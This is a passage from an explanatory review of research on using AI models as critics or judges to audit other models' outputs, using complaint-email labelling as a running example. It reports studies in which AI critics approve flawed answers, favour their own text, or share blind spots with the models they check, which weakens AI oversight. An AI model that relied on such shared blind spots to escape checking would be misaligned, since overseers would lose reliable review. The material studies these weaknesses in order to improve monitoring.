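The annotator's explanation can make auditing harder. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared how well seven models' justifications let a reader verify their answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, wrong answers from frontier models such as Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick were harder to verify than those from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The difference was small for correct answers.

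### Frontier models as critics

Most of the models Zhou and colleagues tested were small, and all are now old. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models as critics of olympiad-level proofs. Models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them. The critics' average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

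The smaller critics did worse than the frontier critics almost entirely because they missed more flaws. They accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, while false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a critic repeated the faulty step and agreed with it, and sometimes it worked out the missing part of the argument itself and gave the proof credit for it.

Naik and colleagues then collected twelve verdicts per proof from each smaller model, using eight different prompts, and accepted a proof only if at least eight verdicts were favourable. This raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one dataset, ahead of the frontier models. They conclude that good proof checking does not require a frontier model. However, they did not collect twelve verdicts per proof from the frontier models, so the result shows that extra calls can make up for a weaker critic, but not how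 well a frontier critic would do with the same extra calls.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), a study of agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands, gives clearer evidence that a stronger model makes a better critic. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task 32 times. Three models then scored the records of those attempts, and the researchers checked whether the attempt each model scored highest had succeeded.

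| Who chose the attempt | Success on TBLite | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

On TBLite, GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models on these tasks, closed 53% of the gap between choosing attempts at random and always choosing correctly, compared with 28% and 31% for the two 9B models. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes although only one had worked, while GLM-5.2 picked the attempt that worked.

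Its lead persisted when Tmax-9B or GLM-5.2 made the attempts, whereas GPT-4o's lead over a 7B critic shrank with stronger annotators. The type of work may explain the difference. A record of an agent's work contains error messages and test results, which give a capable critic evidence that a written solution lacks. Choosing the best of 32 attempts also differs from deciding whether a single attempt succeeded.

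A model with the best overall score can still be weak on one kind of error. One subset of Li and colleagues' test contained only items that at least one judge had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on that subset, scoring 89.7% against 80.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But on answers whose only fault was leaving out a needed qualification, Sonnet scored 59.2%, 11.3 points below Haiku. On another difficult subset, chosen without reference to the judges' mistakes, the two judges best at noticing omissions were among the bottom three overall. The error in the kettle email is also an omission, since the rationale leaves out the faulty lid. A company worried about omissions should test for them separately.

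The age of the models especially limits one of Zhou and colleagues' conclusions. Critics stopped improving on hard problems, but even the best could solve no more than about 60% of those problems, so the experiment could not show what a critic that solves nearly all of them would do. The finding that GPT-4o added little therefore doesn't establish that current frontier models would also add little.

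The effect of annotator strength has better support. Zhou and colleagues found it again when they used Qwen3-235B and two models trained to reason at length as critics. Unlike the other critics, the reasoning models caught more errors on easier problems. None of these studies ran a fuller test, in which several frontier critics would check the same tasks done by annotators of widely different strength, including frontier models.

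### Weak critics for strong models

A weak model might also help a strong one by critiquing its answer, without having to decide whether the answer is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model commented on the answer, and the strong model revised it. The comment could be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case, because the strong model could work out the details.

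On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B scored 71.67% on its own and Qwen3-1.7B scored 40.00%. With the smaller model as critic, the larger one solved 45 problems instead of 43, raising its score to 75.00%, but a difference that small could easily be chance. When the larger model had 16 tries at each problem and needed only one correct final answer, the critic raised its score from 86.67% to 90.00%, again a difference of two problems. With two or four tries, the critic made no difference.

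The experiment also didn't test whether the strong model improves when it revises without a critique. The model worked on each problem twice when it had a critic and only once when it didn't, so the gain might come from the second attempt rather than the critique.

Jin and colleagues did test whether the content of the critique matters, using different models and two other benchmarks. The strong model was Phi-4-14B, and the critic was Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. For each problem, they picked one critique and reused it on all the initial answers. The "best" critique had helped turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had done the reverse. They chose a third at random. The scores below are for 16 tries.

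| | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.84% | 77.82% |
| A separate critique for each answer | 90.40% | 90.76% |
| Best critique, reused | 92.42% | 90.94% |
| Random critique, reused | 87.37% | 88.54% |
| Worst critique, reused | 83.33% | 87.99% |

On the science questions, the worst critique eliminated the gain, which supports the claim that critique quality matters. On IFEval, scores rose about 10 points even after the worst critique, so most of the gain there probably came from revising at all. Picking the best critique required knowing the correct answers, so its score is an upper limit that a user could not expect to reach.

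The same objection partly applies to the training method that Jin and colleagues built on this result. The method trains the strong model to behave as if it had received helpful critiques. It keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct, so it still needs an answer key as well as the weak critic. On 121 held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.22% to a peak of 42.67%, then fell to 39.26% by the last round of training.

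### What a critic adds to a judge

A critic often reports to a person or model that makes the decision, and the report's value then depends on what the decision-maker could have seen unaided. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied this with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, the same model acted as a critic and agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the strong model argued for its answer with no critic.

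The critic raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 on correct and on incorrect answers, by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three of the five pairs of models and hardly changed it in the other two. The gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. The judge also checked the critic's objections for itself. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no clear advantage over the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. For one of them, gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B as judge, the share of correct verdicts that rested on the judge's own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. (Claude Opus made these classifications, without a human check.)

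A judge can wrongly dismiss a good objection. In one programming problem, the proposed program gave the wrong output for an input of zero, and the critic pointed to that case. The judge replied with a table claiming that the program handled zero separately and printed the right number, but the program contained no instruction to do so.

Upgrading the judge from a 35B model to a 122B one cut the critic's benefit on the programming problems from 14.0 points to 3.3, with Qwen3.5-122B as proposer and critic. The larger judge was better at spotting wrong answers without help, but scored almost the same as the smaller one with a critic. Simpler instructions for the 35B judge also roughly halved the benefit, to 7.3 points. The conditions for success are a plausible explanation but need more testing, because the evidence comes from only five pairs of models, all tested on tasks with checkable answers.

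The critics' own mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers. The rates below follow from the published shares of each type of verdict.

| Critic | Task | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of the critic's mistakes that were approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 78% | 1% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 49% | 3% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 73% | 5% | 67% |
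| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 47% | 4% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 63% | 16% | 55% |

The critics approved wrong answers more often than they rejected correct ones, even though wrong answers were a minority in every row. Even so, their objections were not always more reliable than their approvals. Gemini's objections were right 97% of the time and its approvals 88%, while the figures for Opus were 92% and 74%. For gpt-oss-120B they were closer, at 83% and 79%. The Qwen critics' approvals were more reliable than their objections, at 91% against 85% for the 122B model and 81% against 67% for the 35B model, partly because most of the answers they checked were correct.

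Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost the same share of the puzzles on their own, 62.5% and 60.5%, but as critics Gemini caught 35 of 45 wrong answers and Opus caught 23 of 47. Each was checking its own model's answers, however, so the comparison does not separate the critic's skill from how hard the errors were to spot and how prone the critic was to the same errors.

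## Errors that the critic and the audited model share

The annotator labelled the kettle email "not a complaint" because the writer was friendly. A critic that also treats friendliness as a sign of satisfaction will approve that label, even if it catches many other mistakes. The critic's usefulness therefore depends on how often each model is wrong and on whether they are wrong about the same emails.

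Suppose the critic labels every email itself and flags the annotator's label whenever the two differ. The annotator gets 100 of the 1,000 emails wrong, and the critic gets 50 wrong. If their errors are independent, the critic is wrong on 5% of the annotator's 100 mistakes, so they share 5 errors and the critic flags the other 95. If all 50 of the critic's errors are on emails the annotator also got wrong, the critic flags only the other 50.

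Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when they are independent. The middle row below uses ρ = 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found when pairs of models judged the same false claims.

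| Overlap | Shared errors | Wrong labels flagged | False alarms | Errors left if people check every flag | Errors left if software overturns every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 5 | 95 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Correlation of 0.25 | 21 | 79 | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| Complete overlap | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The last column never changes, because overturning every flagged label replaces the annotator's labels with the critic's. Overlap does harm when people review the flags, because the shared errors never reach them. It also makes the critic look better by raising its precision, from 68% in the first row to 100% in the last, so a critic that rarely raises a false alarm may just make the same errors as the annotator.

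### Verifier gain

Lu and colleagues judge a critic by its verifier gain, the accuracy of the outputs it accepts minus the accuracy of all outputs:

verifier gain = (1 − e)(1 − f) / ((1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − d)) − (1 − e)

If an annotator answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a critic with a false-alarm rate of 0.10 accepts 54 of the correct answers. With a detection rate of 0.50, the critic also accepts 20 of the 40 wrong answers, so 54 of the 74 accepted answers (73%) are correct, a gain of 13 points over the annotator's 60%. With a detection rate of 0.80, it accepts only 8 wrong answers, so 54 of 62 (87%) are correct, a gain of 27 points.

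The measure describes a system in which the annotator keeps answering until the critic accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues ran such a system with 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. The gain they calculated from a single round of checking predicted the actual improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three. The method needs an annotator that sometimes gets the question right. If the annotator labels the kettle email "not a complaint" on every attempt, the critic never has a correct label to accept.

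A critic's accuracy can't replace this measure. In the example, the critic with d = 0.50 and f = 0.10 judges 74 of the 100 answers correctly. A critic with d = 0.80 and f = 0.30 also judges 74 correctly, but its gain is 24 points instead of 13. However, it rejects half of all answers, so the annotator has to try more often.

### Self-checking and checking other families

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine benchmarks that ranged from sudoku and school mathematics to science and general knowledge. The models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The prompt presented every answer as a student's work, without identifying the model that wrote it.

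Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another family. Better problem-solvers were more accurate critics overall, but they gained no more from self-checking than weaker models did. They were more likely than weaker models to accept a wrong answer from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept one from another family. Training Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 to reason lowered the gain from self-checking in both families and raised the gain from checking others.

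The proposed explanation is that strong models already check themselves while solving. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already gone over its work, the remaining errors are those it failed to notice, and it may well miss them again. But this comparison covers only four families, and the word "wait" doesn't prove that a model checked anything. A direct test would be to stop a model from checking while it solves and measure whether a separate check then helps more.

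Two simpler effects could produce part of the same pattern. First, an annotator that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, whichever model checks it. A strong model that checks itself is always checking a strong annotator, but when it checks other families, many of the annotators are weaker and have more room to improve. Second, Zhou and colleagues found that strong annotators' errors are harder for critics in general to catch. The averages for self-checking and cross-family checking therefore reflect the annotator's strength as well as the relationship between the two models.

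Lu and colleagues measured how similar the solutions were for each pair among 12 of the models, and found that critics accepted more wrong answers from annotators whose solutions resembled their own. They then repeated the analysis using the probability each critic assigned to an annotator's text, relative to the average across critics for that annotator. Because this compares critics on the same annotator, the annotator's strength can't explain the result. Across model families, critics that assigned an annotator's text a higher relative probability still accepted more of its wrong answers and produced smaller gains, though other differences between the critics could also contribute.

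Gains were also larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on recalling facts, where a critic that doesn't know the fact has nothing to check the answer against.

*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in models that reason about sound recordings. The benchmark contains 3,872 chains of reasoning from six models, divided into 23,497 steps, and critics must find the wrong steps. All six models also served as critics, and four of them did worse on their own reasoning than on other models' reasoning, a pattern the paper calls self-blindness. The gaps were largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open critics in the study. The other two models, Phi-4-Multimodal and Gemma-3n-E4B, did better on their own reasoning.

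A model that mishears a word while answering could easily mishear it again while checking. However, Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1 were also strong at answering the questions, so their mistakes may be hard for any critic to find. Comparing a critic's score on its own answers with its score on other models' answers can't rule that out. That would also require checking whether equally capable critics found the same mistakes.

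### Self-preference and questions the critic cannot answer

Researchers had already noticed that models favour their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defined self-preference as a model scoring its own outputs higher than others' when people consider them equally good. Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognise their own summaries and found that self-preference rose in line with self-recognition, which they took as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it.

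A later paper, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason? (2025)*, used tasks with known answers and found that much of the judges' preference for their own answers was deserved, because the stronger models had given better answers. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions that the judge had answered badly. The judge may favour a wrong answer because it wrote it, or because it can't tell that the answer is wrong.

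Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a control to separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a general tendency to misjudge the same questions. They took questions on which the judge had given a worse answer than another model, and measured how strongly it favoured its own answer. They then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and measured again. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of being better, and other models' wrong answers about 35.2%. For Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 62.0% and about 42.7%, so some real self-preference remained, though the Qwen result is based on only 50 questions.

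In 37,448 comparisons reproducing four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text (2026)* reanalysed data on whether models favour model-written text over human text and likewise found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing.

These results change the remedy more than the risk. The company's critic may approve a wrong label either way. Hiding who wrote the label would remove only the part of the problem caused by authorship, and so would switching to another model that finds the same emails difficult. The company needs a critic that gets right the emails its annotator gets wrong. (The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found within a single conversation is a separate effect, and a fresh session can reduce it.)

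### Overlap between models from different companies

A critic from another company may still share many of the audited model's errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%.

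Some of that excess comes from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But more accurate models also agreed on more of their errors. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5.5 percentage points to the rate of agreement, while having the same developer added 2.2. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* also reports that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

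Models sold under different brands may be the same underlying model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the key for grading other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge marked shared errors as correct. More accurate models lost credit for correct answers to questions that the judge had got wrong.

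The 60% figure is less useful for the emails because, with only two labels, two models that are both wrong always agree. The company needs to know how often both are wrong on the same email. Kohli (2026) measured something closer to this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families each decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

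Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation (φ) of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because the gold labels were majority votes among 100 people and the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. A separate test on choosing the better of two answers also gave the equivalent of about two independent votes.

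Running one critic several times has a similar limit. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses (2026)* shows that repeated checks tend to miss the same errors, so reliability levels off. Suppose the email critic misses 20 of the 100 wrong labels. If each miss were random, a second pass would leave 4. But if the critic approves 12 of those 20 every time, a second pass would leave about 13, and further passes would never catch the remaining 12. Each pass also gives the critic another chance to flag correct labels.

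How much the errors overlap depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help? (2026)* found that all 17 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. It found no question that all 52 models got wrong among 130 graduate-level science questions. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the shared failures in mathematics.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduces the correlation but does little to reduce shared errors. They studied 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, cross-family pairing lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.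 The reason, which follows from the formula, is that two inaccurate models will often be wrong together by chance, even if their errors are unrelated.

Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the actual pair matters far more than choosing models by family. This result is compatible with that of Lu and colleagues, because their critics read another model's answer rather than a fixed claim. Reasoning that resembles the critic's own may make it more likely to accept an answer, an effect that a bare claim wouldn't have.

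A company can detect some shared errors without gold labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. On three sets of claims, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, 8–37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. The check could show without labels that at least 2–11% were false.

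For the emails, one could ask both models in separate sessions whether a message is a complaint and whether it is not a complaint, then look for contradictory answers. This would miss the kettle email if both models consistently called it "not a complaint", because the check can't distinguish a consistent mistake from a correct answer. It therefore gives only a minimum number of shared errors.

### One review from each of two models

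Song compared asking the same model for a second review with asking another model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean. Each of the 30 pieces contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Claude reviewed the work under four conditions, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed it under two each. Three runs of each condition on every piece made 900 review sessions.

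For a single review, changing the model made no clear difference. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3%, and Claude in a fresh session had 28.6%, a gap that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%, so a different but weaker model offered no advantage. Song's results also varied with the type of work. Claude did best on code, but all six cross-model conditions beat all four same-model conditions on the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance.

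In Song's study, one review from Claude and one from GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews from Claude found 64 (42.7%). In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, and both missed the remaining 65. If their detections had been independent, they would have had only about 24 in common and found about 96 between them. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised coverage by only 1.3 points.

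The experiment does not show whether the gain came from using a different model or a better one. On the 29 pieces of work with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing both Claude reviews with GPT-5.4 reviews might have given most of the benefit.

Incomplete records further weaken the comparison. Song excluded 14 failed cross-model sessions in addition to the run of 30 Claude reviews with doubtful records. The other 330 Claude sessions have no saved raw model output, so Song treats them as unverified. The headline result also uses Claude's best run, which found 56 errors, while the other two found 37 and 29. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors and the Claude pairs found 30.0–42.7%.

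The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program matched each finding to the planted errors partly by comparing keywords with descriptions written in Korean. In the run behind the main result, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, while the other reviews were mostly in Korean, so the program could have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

Planted errors are a poor test of shared blind spots. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends measuring a critic on the annotator's own mistakes, because errors from elsewhere can overlap differently with what the critic misses. Song did a small check using existing data on mistakes that GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B had made. Across 649 wrong responses, replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed the share caught by 0.5 percentage points, well within chance. These models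 are old, and the critics judged only whether a response contained an error, so the result may not hold for current critics.

Using a different model as the critic can introduce new false alarms. Song used a keyword search to attribute 187 of the 1,995 cross-model false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of them, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool mentioned in the work did not exist. A critic older than the annotator may be especially prone to this error, since its training data can't cover products released later.

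Song also tested whether critics become more independent when they don't see the original request. The idea is that a critic that sees the request may just check off its requirements, and hiding it forces the critic to look for faults in the work itself.

| Reviewer | F1 with the request | F1 without it | Change | Change if failed sessions score zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% | −0.2 | +0.9 |
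| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% | +3.0 | +0.9 |

Song did not test these changes for significance, and most of the apparent gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash disappears when its failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. The experiment therefore gives little reason to withhold the request. The case for withholding the annotator's account of its work is stronger, because critics can adopt the view of the model they audit, as some AI analysts did when auditing agent transcripts. But a critic of the email labels would still need the company's definition of a complaint.

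## How instructions change a critic's agreement with people

The company can rewrite its definition of a complaint in an afternoon, so guidance is the easiest part of the audit to change. Whether a rewrite helps depends on which error rate it changes. The email critic flags 80% of the wrong labels and 15% of the correct ones, and reversing every label it flags leaves 155 errors. A definition that cut false alarms to 5% without affecting detection would leave 65. Instructions that led the critic to flag 95% of the wrong labels and 25% of the correct ones would leave 230.

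### A bare request to check the work

A critic that receives only the work and an instruction to check it has to supply its own standard. People in that position disagree. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three members of their team at Google judge 52 automatically generated patches for software bugs. Every patch made the failing test pass, and the raters had to decide whether it really fixed the bug. When each rater worked from requirements they had written themselves, Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was only 0.31. They disagreed about the cause of the bug and about whether unnecessary changes made a patch invalid.

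In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had models grade answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, with basic instructions but no answer key. GPT-4o's agreement with human analysts, measured by kappa, was 0.48, and Phi-4's was 0.27. On average, the models accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves.

### Rubrics

A rubric lists the criteria that the work must meet. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, pairs of raters who applied the same rubric reached kappas of 0.53 to 0.84. Three new raters, using rubrics that followed a common template, reached 0.66.

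The team then had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the known fix. Developers corrected 44 of the 50 drafts, for example by deleting requirements that only the known fix could satisfy. Gemini then used the rubrics to judge 115 patches for 48 bugs, and its kappa with the raters' agreed verdicts was 0.57. The published figures imply that it rejected about 7% of the valid patches and about 69% of the invalid ones.

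On the 70% of patches where the three raters had agreed from the start, kappa was 0.75 and the detection rate was about 83%. Subtracting those patches from the total shows that the critic caught fewer than half of the invalid patches among those the raters had disputed. However, the raters used the same rubrics as the critic, so if a rubric left out a requirement, both could approve a bad patch and that would count as agreement.

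Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clarifying the criteria that models disagree on improves a rubric. They split each rubric into separate criteria, measured how often five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disagreed on each one, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the most disputed. As a control, Claude rewrote the same number of other criteria in the same way.

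On 400 news summaries, the rewrite that clarified the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. The control rewrite left it at about 0.57. But the judges' agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change when the criteria were clearer (estimated change −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). In all three of the study's datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher with the control rewrite, though chance could explain those differences.

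The editing model had no human labels, so it could remove an ambiguity by choosing one reading but could not check whether people would choose the same one. A company that keeps rewriting its definition of "complaint" until two models agree could end up with one that its own staff would not accept.

A longer grading prompt can also do worse than a plain one. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, includes physicians' verdicts on whether a response meets a given criterion. Han and Kim found that its official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, scored 0.619 on macro-F1, 0.062 lower than the plain guideline. The comparison was exploratory and the judges ran at low reasoning settings, so the result might not hold at higher settings.

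### Known error types in the Apache emails

Unlike a rubric, which describes correct work, a list of error types describes the mistakes an annotator tends to make. Dunivin and colleagues built such a list for the Apache emails after GPT-4o's labels turned out worse than its test results had suggested. Its F1 on the 120 test emails had ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 across the six kinds of argument, or codes, but on the full collection it produced more positives than expected for several codes.

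In the audit of 360 positive labels, 60 per code, the share of invalid labels ranged from 8% for arguments about corporate involvement to 53% for arguments about mentors. Every invalid label fell under one or both of two error types:

- **Misinterpretation:** the label breaks the code's definition. GPT-4o might, for example, count an email as an assessment of mentoring just because the writer mentions being a mentor.
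- **Meta-discussion:** the email debates whether a criterion should count, without using it to assess the project. Writers often argued about whether a rule was really Apache policy, for instance.

In the company's inbox, meta-discussion would be a customer asking what the complaints procedure covers without reporting any problem.

The critic's prompt has three layers. The first gives GPT-4o the role of an expert reviewer checking another AI's decisions. The second defines the two error types and specifies when to reject a label. For two of the codes, it also includes warnings against specific mistakes, such as treating the length of a mentorship as evidence of its quality. The third contains the material to check and an instruction to write a short analysis before the verdict.

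The team's early prompt used a rigid decision tree, which seemed to distract the critic from the rule that it should accept a label if any of the reasons given for it holds up. A critic that breaks this rule raises more false alarms, because each extra reason the annotator gives is another chance to find a fault. With a simpler prompt that stated the rule outright, the critic wrongly rejected fewer labels, but the study gives no rates for the earlier prompts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

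The team ran the critic on the four codes with the most invalid labels. The counts and rates below follow from its published figures.

| Code | Invalid labels among 60 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Kappa with the human auditor | Valid share of positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 32 | 84% | 25% | 0.60 | 47% → 81% |
| Technical and market | 28 | 75% | 6% | 0.70 | 53% → 81% |
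| Cultural alignment | 16 | 75% | 7% | 0.69 | 73% → 91% |
| Policy compliance | 12 | 58% | 0% | 0.69 | 80% → 91% |

These results may somewhat overstate the critic's performance, because Dunivin and colleagues tested it on the same emails they had used to draw up the error types. They also didn't run a critic without the list, so the table shows how well the whole prompt worked but not how much the list contributed.

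*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) came closer to testing that contribution. Its auditor criticised models' answers to questions about cause and effect, and the models then revised them. In one version, the critique also named the suspected error, such as a confounder (a hidden factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect), and the model had to draw a diagram of the causes before answering. The accuracy gain rose from 5.3 to 9.7 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and from 5.3 to 8.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with an equally firm critique without these additions. Results improved for four of the five models but got worse for GPT-4o. Because the two additions were tested together, the diagram could account for some of the benefit.

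A critic can also correctly reject an answer but mislead the reviser by naming the wrong type of error. Chang and Geng's auditor was right 86% of the time when it diagnosed confounding, but only 14.5% of the time when it diagnosed feedback loops.

### What happened to the mentor labels

The human auditor found 53% of the 60 mentor labels invalid, the critic rejected 57%, and the critic's recall was 0.84. These three published figures are enough to calculate the full counts for the mentor labels.

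| | Critic rejects | Critic keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label invalid | 27 | 5 | 32 |
| Label valid | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 34 | 26 | 60 |

After the audit, 21 of the 26 remaining positives were valid, so precision rose from 47% to 81%. The number of wrong decisions fell from 32 to 12, but the audit also removed 7 of the 28 valid labels. A researcher who wants a clean set of examples might accept that loss, but one counting how often people discuss mentors would now get a slightly low count.

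The same critic would add errors to a code that has few. Corporate involvement has an 8% error rate, so about 5 of 60 labels are invalid. At the mentor critic's rates, it would reject about 4 of those 5 but also about 14 of the 55 valid labels, raising wrong decisions from 5 to about 15. The precision of the remaining positives would still rise from 92% to 98%, so a team that looked only at precision would think the audit had worked. By the break-even condition, this critic helps only when more than 23% of the labels it reviews are wrong. Dunivin and colleagues left the labels for corporate involvement alone.

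They also estimated how the whole pipeline performed on 150 emails drawn at random:

| Code | F1 before the critic | F1 after the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Technical and market | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The two largest gains are probably overstated. GPT-4o had given the mentor label to only 7 of the 150 emails, too few to estimate precision. The team instead used the precision from the audit of 60 and multiplied it by the share of the 150 emails with a positive label. A critic that only removes positives can't increase the number of valid ones, but for mentors this calculation puts valid positives at 2.2% of all emails before the critic and 2.7% after it.

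The critic rejected 2 of the 7 mentor labels in the random sample but 34 of 60 in the audit, so the two samples don't match. If it had rejected labels in the random sample at the audit's rates, the gain in F1 for mentors would have been closer to 0.05 than 0.25. The technical and market estimate has the same problem. The audit of 60 labels per code is therefore better evidence that the critic helped.

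### Worked examples

Worked examples show the critic where the boundary between verdicts lies. Han and Kim cite two earlier studies in which concrete examples tended to raise agreement with people. More complex rubrics lowered agreement in one of the studies, and having a model elaborate the criteria lowered it in the other.

Who labels the examples matters. In Han and Kim's own experiment, the examples came from items on which all five judges had given the same verdict. These examples show what the judges already agree on, including any mistake they share, which may be one reason clearer criteria brought the judges no closer to people. The control criteria also received examples more often than the clearer criteria (16 of 23 against 12 of 23), which complicates the comparison.

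The kettle email would be a useful example for the email critic if the company paired it with a friendly question about returns that reports no fault. The pair would show that the label depends on whether the email reports a fault, not on its tone. This would mainly help the critic catch missed complaints. To reduce false alarms, the company would need examples of correct labels that the critic had wrongly flagged.

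### Reference answers

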